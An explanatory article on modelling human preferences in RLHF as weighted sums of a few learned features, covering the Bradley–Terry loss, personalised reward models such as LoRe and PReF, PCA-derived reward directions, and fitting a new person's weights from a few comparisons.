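# Linear reward functions over a few learned features: how many features human preferences need, and what the simple form buys

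## Reward functions, comparisons and the weighted sum of features

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, giving higher numbers to behaviour that somebody wants more. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the reward function defines the task, because training pushes the system towards whatever scores well. For a chess program the rule is short (one for a win, zero for a loss). Nobody can write out the rule for a language model that answers questions from the public, so developers estimate it from people's judgements and then train the model against the estimate. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, the reward function takes a prompt x and a response y and gives a single number, r(x, y).

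Most developers estimate r with a neural reward model, a large neural network that takes in the prompt and the response and outputs the score. The reward can also be a weighted sum of a few features, each a measured property of the response, such as its brevity. A neural network learns the features from many people's choices, and a short list of weights then describes what one person values. How well this works depends on how many features it takes to describe human preferences.

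### From choices to numbers

Developers could ask people to write ideal responses or to score each response. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that writing ideal responses at scale is expensive and mentally demanding, while most people can pick the better of two responses. The problem with scores is that people give them inconsistently.

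In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human feedback. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. Consistent comparisons were much easier to get than consistent scores. The team also used artificial feedback to test whether a network learns more from comparisons or from scores. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither was reliably better.

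A comparison yields only a choice, and the reward function has to output a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points gives the odds of a win.

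*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model, in which each response has a noisy score and the person picks the response with the higher score. If the difference between the two scores follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the probability of picking y₁ is exactly the sigmoid of the average difference divided by the spread of the noise. Rewards are therefore measured relative to how inconsistent a person's choices are, so doubling every reward describes someone with the same tastes who chooses more consistently.

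To fit a reward function, developers look for the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. They multiply the probabilities of all the choices and take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum with one term for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The term equals log 2, about 0.693, when the two responses score the same, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and the zero point of the scale is not identified.

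The model makes assumptions that people's choices do not always satisfy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several: there is no separate outcome for a tie, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C, and a response has the same reward whatever the alternative was. Ties are the easiest to handle. Christiano and colleagues counted one as half a choice for each clip. They also allowed a 10% chance that an answer was random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Circular preferences are harder to accommodate, because any rule that gives each response one fixed number puts the responses in a single order, whether the rule is a huge network or a sum of three terms.

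### The weighted sum

A feature map, written φ, is a function that turns a prompt and a response into d numbers, the feature values φ₁ to φ_d. The weights w are another d numbers, which state how much a person values each feature. The reward is their product, term by term:

r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

The reward is linear in the features, so an extra unit of warmth adds the same amount to the score whether the response is long or short. The features need not be linear in the text. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that φ can be an arbitrarily complex function of its inputs. To measure whether a response backs its claims with good sources, for example, φ might have to be a network with billions of parameters. Everyone shares that network, and only w differs from person to person.

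Suppose the three features are brevity, warmth and sourcing. Ana likes short answers and a warm tone and does not care about sources, so her weights are (2, 1, 0). Carl also likes short answers but finds warmth irritating, and his weights are (2, −1, 0). Both see the same two responses to a question. The first is shorter, cooler and better sourced than the second, with feature differences of (0.5, −0.4, 0.3).

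| | Difference (first minus second) | Ana: weight × difference | Carl: weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Warmth | −0.4 | 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4 | −1 × (−0.4) = 0.4 |
| Sourcing | 0.3 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 |
| Reward gap | | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Chance of preferring the first | | about 65% | about 80% |

Ana and Carl would both probably pick the first response, and Carl is more likely to do so. The comparison adds 0.44 to the loss if Ana picks the first response and 1.04 if she picks the second. She has a 65% chance of picking the first, so neither choice would be surprising, and one choice is little evidence about her weights.

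### Hand-coded features, raw input, learned features

The weighted sum is older than the neural reward model. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They used a table with one reward per state when the state space was small, and approximated the reward with a linear function when it was large or infinite. They also found that the problem is inherently ambiguous, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

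Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the linear form to driving on a simulated highway. One of them drove for two minutes in a chosen style, while 15 hand-picked features recorded which lane the car was in and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. From a careful drive, the algorithm learned a weight of −0.077 for collisions and +0.032 for the right-hand lane. The collision weight was +0.234 when the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible.

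The method's guarantee also depends on linearity. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the expected total reward for a way of driving is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A program that matches the expert's expected feature totals therefore earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The guarantee does not extend to the weights the method finds, and Abbeel and Ng claim only that these "generally make intuitive sense". They also observed that linearity does not limit which rewards can be represented if the features are rich enough, since a separate feature for every combination of state and action can represent any reward. In practice somebody had to think of the features, and Abbeel and Ng end the paper by asking for ways to construct them automatically.

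Roboticists kept the weighted sum of features but learned the weights from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In one widely used driving simulator, the features were hand-coded formulas for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. An earlier study with this approach had found much the same reward function for every participant, which could mean that people want the same driving or that the features were too coarse to capture their differences. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tested the second possibility. For each of 15 participants, they trained a small neural network on that person's answers and added its output to the sum as a fifth feature. Accuracy on new comparisons rose by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15. The exception was the participant whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted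 best. The original features were therefore too coarse for at least some people, and adding a learned feature partly corrected this while keeping the weighted sum.

By then, other researchers had given up the weighted sum of features. The closest predecessors of Christiano and colleagues used rewards linear in hand-coded features and handled systems with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots that had dozens of degrees of freedom, and with Atari games for which they engineered no features, so they had a deep network learn the reward from the observations. It is not clear how anyone would write a formula for a good backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also used a deep network, in this case a convolutional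 one, a type suited to images. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text.

Recent work has returned to weighted sums but keeps the deep network, using it as the feature map. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this a reward-feature model. *LoRe*, by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) at Meta and two universities, describes a basis of reward functions. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that the two architectures are the same and that a third group proposed it at about the same time. Each method fits the features and weights jointly to many people's choices.

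### What is new about it

Ordinary neural reward models already end in a weighted sum. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a linear layer that maps the network's final internal values to one score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did this in 2019, and *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms, still does. Reward models with more elaborate final layers also tend to end in a weighted sum. The one in *OR Else* passes 2,048 internal values through a small non-linear network whose last step is a weighted sum of 512 values.

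Both the old and new models can therefore be written as r = w·φ, and they differ in how many features φ contains. In the reward model that Bose and colleagues built on, φ has 4,096 unnamed entries, and the training data does not supply names for them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the score as, ideally, an approximation to the product of a response's qualities and their true weights, but the label on a comparison records only which response won. Ana likes brevity and has no particular liking for sources, but when she picks the shorter, cooler, better-sourced answer, the label does not show which of those qualities she liked.

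The short form still uses all 4,096 values. In the simplest version of LoRe, each feature is a weighted sum of them, so a person's reward is also linear in them. But each person's 4,096 weights must be a mixture of a few lists of weights that everyone shares. Without this restriction, fitting a model to a new person would mean estimating 4,096 weights from perhaps a dozen comparisons.

The other departure is to give each person their own weights, whereas a standard reward model fits one weight vector to everybody's choices at once. Barreto and colleagues consider a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves the 49% unhappy every time, and one that alternates in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Ana and Carl have the same problem because they disagree about warmth. A single vector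 fitted to both would end up near (2, 0, 0), since their views on warmth cancel. If two responses differed only by one unit of warmth, this vector would give each a 50% chance of being chosen, while Ana would pick the warmer one 73% of the time and Carl 27%.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model is enough to adapt it to each person. They used 500 artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of text. After ten comparisons per user, the refitted model predicted no better than the original, which had been trained on pooled data. Their own model, which learned its features from data that recorded who made each choice, was right about 70% of the time. They conclude that features learned without regard to who was choosing do not capture how people differ. That is plausible, but ten comparisons are also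 very few for adjusting so many weights, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, it matters that their model combines a few features, learned from data that records who chose what, with a separate weight vector for each person.

Those who favour this form expect it to make rewards easier to store, read and compare. Storing Ana's preferences takes three numbers rather than a copy of a network. If the features have clear meanings, anyone can look at her weights and see that she likes short, warm answers. Comparing her weights with Carl's shows that they disagree only about warmth. However, the sum can express only what its features measure. If Ana also cares about humour and no feature measures it, no choice of weights will represent that preference.

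## Learning shared features from many people's choices

The reward-feature model and LoRe learn their features from people's choices. So does PReF (personalization via reward factorization), which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues developed independently in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025).

All three start from ordinary comparisons and add only a label for the rater who made each choice. The label can be a random number, since it just has to show which choices came from the same person.

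### People as rows, responses as columns

The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from other people's ratings. The table below has a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. Each cell holds the reward gap between the two responses for that person. The rows are for Ana and Carl, from the earlier example, and Mia, who cares only about warmth.

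| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature differences (brevity, warmth, sourcing) | (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) | (−1.0, 0.5, 0) | (0.2, 1.0, −0.5) |
| Ana, weights (2, 1, 0) | 0.6 | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| Carl, weights (2, −1, 0) | 1.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Mia, weights (0, 1, 0) | −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Mia's row is half of Ana's minus half of Carl's, however many columns the table has. The table has rank 2, meaning that two rows are enough to build all the others. The rank is 2 even though there are three features, because nobody in this example cares about sourcing. Any table of rank d can be factored into a tall, thin table of weights, with d numbers per person, and a short, wide table of features, with d numbers per column. This is a low-rank factorisation, which Bose and colleagues write as P = WR. Their columns represent single responses, while PReF's represent pairs. This makes little difference,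 because the column for a pair is one response's column minus the other's.

We observe only people's choices, each a noisy sign of whether one reward gap is positive or negative, and most cells of the table are empty. Statisticians had already shown that a low-rank table can be recovered from such data. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, gave early guarantees. Park, Neeman and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, proved that a table of rank r requires about r × (1 + items/people) comparisons per person, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can use fewer. With 10,000 people, 1,000 films and rank 5, that is about 5.5 comparisons per person, ignoring the logarithmic factors. Modelling each person separately would require a number of comparisons per person that grows with the number of films.

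The same formula shows why the method does not carry over directly to language models, where the items are all possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and texts of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible texts has more than 9,000 digits, so the ratio of items to people is far too large. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the table of features with a network that computes the feature values from the text. A response that nobody has judged then gets values similar to those of responses like it.

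### One loss for the features and all the weights

The training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss with a separate weight vector for each person i:

loss(φ, w₁, …, w_N) = Σ over people i, Σ over i's comparisons, of −log σ(wᵢ · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)])

Bose and colleagues also divide each person's sum by the number of comparisons that person made, so that prolific raters do not dominate. Training adjusts φ and all the weight vectors together. A comparison by Ana changes the shared features and her own weights, but not Carl's.

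The rater labels matter most where people disagree. Suppose two responses differ only in warmth, and Ana picks the warmer one while Carl picks the cooler one. In pooled data, the two choices cancel. With labels, Ana's weight on warmth can be positive and Carl's negative. Fitting both choices then pushes the feature map towards a larger difference in measured warmth between the two responses, so the disagreement is evidence that warmth is a feature worth including.

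Training produces a feature network and a table of weights for the raters. For a new person, developers keep the network frozen and fit only d weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. Barreto and colleagues warn against giving the network too much capacity or too many features, since the model can then turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with no shared features that would carry over to anyone else.

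The three versions differ in their details:

| | Reward-feature model | LoRe | PReF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map in the experiments | Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, with its last layer replaced by d outputs | A linear layer on the frozen internal values of an existing reward model | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a smaller language model, with a linear layer on top |
| Weights | Any sign | Non-negative, summing to 1 | Any sign, with a penalty on large values |
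| Training | Plain gradient descent | Gradient descent (the Adam variant) | A singular value decomposition first, then gradient descent |

### Three ways to build LoRe's features

Bose and colleagues describe three feature maps of increasing flexibility and suggest choosing among them based on the use case and the amount of data. All three start from the embedding e(x, y), which is the 4,096 final internal values of an existing reward model trained on pooled comparisons.

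The simplest map is a single linear layer, φ(x, y) = A e(x, y), where A is a matrix with one row per feature. The layers before it stay frozen. The second map replaces A with a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of embedding values, such as warmth that counts only when the prompt is personal. The third also adjusts the earlier layers of the reward model using LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a large network by training only small low-rank corrections to its weight matrices. LoRA is unrelated to LoRe, apart from the low rank. Only the third map can capture qualities that are missing from the frozen embedding.

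All their experiments use the linear layer and choose the number of features by cross-validation. With 5 features and 1,000 raters, the model has 5 × 4,096 + 5 × 1,000 = 25,480 trainable parameters. Variational preference learning, an earlier method that encodes each person's choices with a neural network, has about 2.4 million in the same comparison.

Barreto and colleagues' last-layer experiment left open whether the features of a pooled reward model miss the ways in which people differ. LoRe's success with such a small model suggests that they don't always. Its embedding also comes from a pooled reward model, yet a linear layer trained on top of it with rater labels predicted new people's choices better than a shared reward did on all three datasets that Bose and colleagues tried. At least that embedding, then, contained much of the relevant variation. The remaining problem was to find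 the few directions that matter without estimating thousands of weights from ten comparisons. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups used different embeddings and different data.

### When weights cannot be negative

In LoRe, a person's weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so Carl's weight of −1 on warmth is not allowed. LoRe can represent him only if some feature goes up as warmth goes down.

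Three features are enough for Ana and Carl: 3 × brevity, 3 × warmth and −3 × warmth. Ana's weights are (2/3, 1/3, 0) and Carl's are (2/3, 0, 1/3). These weights give exactly the same rewards as before. If weights could be negative, two features would be enough.

If each feature must measure a single quality, this constraint could double the number of features, with one for each like and one for each dislike. If features can mix qualities, it adds far fewer. LoRe can express only weighted averages of its features, so everyone's reward must fit inside the shape that has those features as its corners. Three corners can enclose any group of people whose tastes vary in two dimensions, and d + 1 corners are enough for d dimensions. This fits Barreto and colleagues' judgement that the constraint only slightly restricts what the model can express. A newcomer with unusually strong tastes is a more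 practical worry. If training had placed the corners at Ana and Carl, Mia would lie outside, because her row requires subtracting Carl's.

LoRe's largest simulated test could not reveal a problem of this kind, because its 2,000 artificial users all satisfied the constraint by construction. Bose and colleagues generated each one as a weighted average of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Barreto and colleagues used artificial users who like or dislike each property with equal strength, and such users would have been a harder test of the constraint.

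### Why joint training is unstable

Fitting the weights is easy when the features are fixed, because the loss is then convex, so moving downhill leads to its lowest point. Fitting the weights and features together is harder, because the loss depends on their product and is generally no longer convex.

The loss is not convex in the weights and features together, even with one person, one comparison and one feature. If the weight and the feature difference are both 1, their product is 1 and the loss is 0.31. If both are −1, the product and the loss are the same. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are 0 and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex loss cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Training can also stall at this midpoint, because changing either number alone leaves the product at 0. With many people and features there are many such points, and where training ends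 up depends on where it starts. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it can settle on trivial or uninformative weights.

They address this by starting training close to a good solution. They put the raters' choices in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each person and a column for each pair, and apply a singular value decomposition (SVD). This standard technique finds the rank-d table closest to the original in squared error and expresses it as a product of two factors, which provide starting weights for each rater and starting feature differences for each pair. They then train the network to predict those feature differences from the text, and finally train the network and weights together on the joint loss. The starting point is crude because it treats a single yes or no as a probability, but it still captures the main patterns of agreement despite the noise.

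The second part of the recipe penalizes the squared size of the weights. Without this penalty, nothing in the loss fixes the scale, because multiplying every weight by 10 and dividing every feature by 10 changes no prediction. The team found that either the weights or the features tended to become very large. (Features can also be mixed with one another without changing any prediction, which matters for interpreting them.) In principle, the features can still grow while the weights shrink, but in practice training converged more consistently with the penalty.

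To test the SVD and the penalty, Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models on the same data from different random seeds, then repeated this with each part removed. Without the SVD, training began from random values and results varied much more from run to run, especially for new people. Removing the penalty also increased the variation.

Simpler versions may be less prone to this instability. Bose and colleagues describe no special starting point, and LoRe's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point over 20 random splits of the data. Training is probably less likely to fail with a linear layer on frozen embeddings and weights that cannot grow.

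In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that these methods estimate each person's weights in isolation and as a single point, with no indication of how reliable the estimate is. They instead use a network to turn a person's comparisons into a bell curve in a space shared by everyone. Each feature also has a bell curve there, and the person's weights depend on which features' curves lie closest to theirs. The authors also change the training loss to shrink the reward gap when the features a person values favour different responses. If two features each have a weight of ½, and one favours the first response by 3 while the other favours the second by 1, the plain gap is 1, which gives a 73% predicted chance that the person prefers the first response. The adjusted gap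 is 0.62, which gives 65%.

The method beat both LoRe and PReF on three benchmarks, but the adjustment treats conflict between features as uncertainty about the person. Even if Ana is quite sure how much brevity she would give up for warmth, the loss would still give less weight to her choice between a short, cold answer and a long, warm one.

### Several people judging the same pair

PReF's table is useful only if different people have judged the same pairs of responses. If each column contains only one choice, a rank-1 table fits the data perfectly, because everyone can have the same weight and each column can be set to match its one choice. The data then can't distinguish an unusual person from an unusual pair of responses.

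Shenfeld and colleagues note that most available datasets have little or no overlap between raters. PRISM, a collection of conversations between some 1,500 people around the world and various language models, has none, because each participant judged responses in their own conversations. The team therefore created overlap by giving GPT-4o the profiles that PRISM's participants had written and asking it to choose as each person would. They simulated 50 people for each of 2,262 pairs of responses, but the resulting 110,000 or so choices filled only about 3% of the table of people and pairs. Their other dataset has a full table of 84 simulated users and 100 pairs, but each user is only a combination of two traits, such as a liking for formal and concise answers.

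They describe learning without overlap as ill-posed, which is true of the table but too strong for the whole method. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on PRISM's original human choices, and it predicted new people's choices better than a shared reward did. The feature network makes this possible. If Ana and Carl judge different pairs, and one response in each pair is much warmer, the network can use both choices to learn about the same feature. Overlap lets us compare people directly, and the SVD initialization requires it, but similar pairs can partly replace identical ones.

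More suitable data now exist. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. These sets are a small part of the collection, but the judgements come from real people.

According to the same work, the responses must also differ in ways people care about. If both responses are equally warm, the choice between them contains no information about how much weight anyone gives to warmth. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found wide variation within each country along two standard dimensions of values: traditional versus secular, and economic and physical security versus self-expression. In English, the 21 language models they tested nearly always gave responses that reflected secular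 and self-expressive values. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses did not contain one that reflected traditional values, or one that put security first. A person whose faith matters to them when they write about a bereavement could not have shown this by choosing among such responses.

To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", and the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. They tested standard training methods rather than reward features, but a feature map depends on its training pairs in the same way. The PReF paper had taken a similar precaution in its simulations, rewriting one response in each pair to suit a randomly chosen user.

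### Many raters or many comparisons

Suppose that a developer can pay for 6,000 comparisons. They could come from 60 people who make 100 each, or from 600 who make 10. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that favours the second plan. It limits how far the loss measured on the training data can be from the true average loss over the whole population, including people who supplied no data. For m raters with n comparisons each, and a given reward model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

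|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss is capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance of people's average losses. Only V_within is divided by n, so collecting more comparisons per rater measures those raters more precisely but does not reduce the chance that they are unlike everyone else.

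Taking V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 as an illustration, the bound works out as follows:

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 60 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.008 |

With 60 raters, going from 100 comparisons each to infinitely many hardly changes the bound. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when the developer draws a new rater at random for each one.

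That last result is a poor guide to collecting data for learning features. If 6,000 people each make one choice, no rater label appears twice, so the labels add no information to the pooled data. Seeing that people who like warmth also tend to like brevity requires at least two choices from the same person. Similarly, *Preference Completion* shows that recovering everyone's preferences takes at least r comparisons per person. The two results are compatible because the bound concerns how well the training loss approximates the true loss, not how many comparisons are needed to recover each person's preferences. When Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to new people, they assume further comparisons from each person for fitting the weights, which the budget of 6,000 does not include. It is therefore reasonable to recruit as many raters as possible and ask each for enough comparisons to estimate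 their weights.

The bound is also more useful for predicting whether a change will help than how much it will help. The version that covers a fitted model adds a term for how many different models the training could have produced. The general estimate of that term grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, so for language it exceeds the size of any realistic dataset. A tighter version exists for logistic regression on fixed embeddings. In simulations, accuracy for new people rose as the number of raters went from 20 to 100. But the number of comparisons per rater stayed roughly constant, so the total grew fivefold, and the experiment did not test how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters.

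### Features without rater labels

Most existing preference data has no rater labels. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) extract features from such data to build what they call decomposed reward models. They use a fixed language model or reward model to embed the responses in 550,000 comparisons, then subtract the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction in which they vary most at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction becomes a feature. The method requires no training beyond that of the network that supplies the embeddings.

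Their argument for expecting these directions to match preferences starts from the usual loss. Let z be one embedding difference, centred so that the average z is zero, and look for the weights w that maximise

J(w) = average of log σ(w·z) − λ‖w‖²

At the maximum the gradient is zero:

average of (1 − σ(w·z)) z − 2λw = 0

When w·z is small, 1 − σ(w·z) is approximately ½ + c(w·z) for some constant c. The ½ drops out because the average z is zero, which leaves cΣw = 2λw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Σ therefore only rescales w, so w is an eigenvector of Σ, which is a principal component of the differences.

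Luo and colleagues call the relationship approximate, but the derivation has a more serious problem. Because the constant c is −¼, the equation has a nonzero solution only if Σ has a negative eigenvalue. A covariance matrix never has one, so the only solution is w = 0. The problem comes from the first step, centring, which removes the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. That difference shows which direction people prefer.

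The components depend very little on which response people chose. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of z but doesn't change the product of z with itself, from which Σ is built. Apart from the centring, the method would find the same directions if every choice were reversed. It finds how paired responses differ, then uses people's preferences in a few comparisons to determine how much weight each direction gets. One advantage over a pooled reward is that Ana's and Carl's opposite choices about warmth no longer cancel. But the components are ordered by how much the text varies, so a quality that varies little between responses may rank far down the list even if people disagree sharply about it.

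Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 components. On RPR, a benchmark with categories such as humour and scientific rigour, they weighted the components using 5 comparisons from a category and predicted the rest. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, they used 15 comparisons. They also applied the same weighting procedure to 100 random directions. The table gives overall accuracy in percent. Where they tried two kinds of random direction, it gives the better result.

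| Source of embeddings | Benchmark | One shared reward | 100 random directions | 100 principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B language model | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |
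| Gemma-2-9B language model | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The principal components did best in every row. But in the first row, random directions account for 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained, so most of that improvement came from reweighting many directions to suit the category. The components matter more with the Gemma-2-9B language model, which had no reward training to shape its embeddings. With that model, random directions did worse than the shared reward on RPR.

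Some single components also matched recognisable qualities. One component from the Gemma-2B reward model was right on 96% of the humour comparisons, against 69% for the shared reward. The researchers used the test data to pick the best of 100 components, which inflates the figure, but luck cannot explain it. With about 80 comparisons in a category, the best of 100 sets of random guesses would be expected to score around 64%.

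In all these tests, each "user" is a category of comparisons with a single criterion, such as being funny. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the components can represent the preferences of real people, who combine several criteria and are less consistent.

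## Fitting one person's weights from a few comparisons

With the feature map frozen, fitting a new person's d weights is a logistic regression. Suppose that the new person is Ana, and let z be the chosen response's feature values minus the rejected one's in a comparison she has answered. Developers find the weights w that minimise

loss(w) = Σ over her comparisons of log(1 + e^(−w·z)) + (β/2)‖w‖²

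The sum is the Bradley–Terry loss, and β sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

### A loss with a single lowest point

This loss is convex, as its curvature shows. At w, the curvature is the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ + βI, where p = σ(w·z)

The terms in the sum never curve downwards, and βI adds upward curvature in every direction. The loss therefore has a single lowest point, which training can reach from any starting weights.

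Without the penalty, there may be no such point. If some set of weights predicts all of Ana's answers correctly, which is likely when she has given only a few, then multiplying those weights by 10 lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing during fitting. If she has answered fewer comparisons than there are features, many sets of weights also fit equally well. LoRe uses no penalty, but its weights can't keep growing because they must sum to 1. With four comparisons and more than five features, several sets of weights can still fit equally well.

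A single lowest point can still be far from Ana's true weights. The table shows the fit with β = 1 for the three pairs of responses from earlier, assuming she gives the more probable answer each time.

| Comparisons answered | Brevity | Warmth | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| Pairs 1 and 2 | 0.53 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| Pairs 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
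| Ana's true weights | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After one answer, the fitted weight on warmth is negative, because the response Ana picked happened to be the less warm one. Pair 2 involves a similar tradeoff between brevity and warmth, so her second answer makes the error worse. Her answer to pair 3 corrects it. All the fitted weights are too small because, with so few answers, the penalty affects the fit more than the answers do.

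### Each answer as a cut

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats fitting the weights as a geometry problem. Every possible w is a point in d-dimensional space. If Ana never makes a mistake and picks the first response in pair 1, then 0.5w₁ − 0.4w₂ + 0.3w₃ must be at least zero. The points where it equals zero form a plane through the origin, and Ana's weights lie on one side of it. Mia's weights lie on the other side, so this answer rules them out. Carl's weights are on the same side as Ana's, but her choice in pair 3 rules them out.

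After several answers, the weights consistent with all of them form a cone with flat sides. Doubling every weight keeps w inside the cone, so error-free answers can determine only the direction of w, not its length.

The most useful question halves the remaining region whichever answer the person gives. Shi and Knox compute a central point of the region and ask about a pair whose plane passes through it. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the allowed error. With five features, the direction of the weights has four degrees of freedom. Locating each to within 1% of its range means finding one part in 100⁴, which takes at least 27 questions, even if each one halves the region exactly.

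Shi and Knox work with measurable outcomes, such as a trip's length and cost, so they can invent two trips with any difference they like and ask which one a person prefers. With learned features of text, someone has to find or write two responses that differ in the required way.

The method is theoretical, with no experiments, and it depends heavily on the assumption that answers contain no errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ana picks the second response in pair 1 about 35% of the time, and the cut would then permanently remove her true weights. Later answers could not reveal the mistake, because each new question splits the remaining region and either answer leaves part of it. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that answers never conflict. Mistakes also become more likely as the region shrinks, because a plane through the middle of a small region passes close to Ana's true weights,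 and she then finds the two responses almost equally good. Exaggerating the difference between the responses would help. Logistic regression instead makes weights on the wrong side of the plane less likely without ruling them out, so later answers can make them more likely again.

### Asking about the most uncertain pair

PReF allows for noisy answers when choosing its questions. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a random pair, fit the weights, and draw a confidence region around the estimate that contains the true weights with high probability. The region is an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the matrix H, and it is widest in the directions that earlier comparisons covered least. Comparisons with a predictable answer barely narrow it, because p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and only 0.045 when the reward gap is 3.

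For any candidate pair, the uncertainty is the most that the predicted reward gap could change if w moved around within the region. This works out as

uncertainty(z) = ζ √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where ζ is the radius of the region. The next question is the pair with the largest value. After Ana has answered pair 1, the uncertainty (with ζ = 1) is 1.07 for pair 2 and 1.12 for pair 3, so the method would ask about pair 3, the one that gets the sign of her warmth weight right.

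The tightest known confidence region for logistic regression changes shape with each candidate w, so searching it takes too much computation. Shenfeld and colleagues fix the shape at the current estimate, but the radius they must then use can grow exponentially with the number of features. This makes the region useless for judging how well Ana's weights are known. It doesn't affect which question is chosen, because ζ multiplies every pair's uncertainty by the same amount.

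The team can also generate a new pair instead of searching through existing ones. They compute the most informative feature difference, then steer a language model towards one response with half of that difference and another with minus half.

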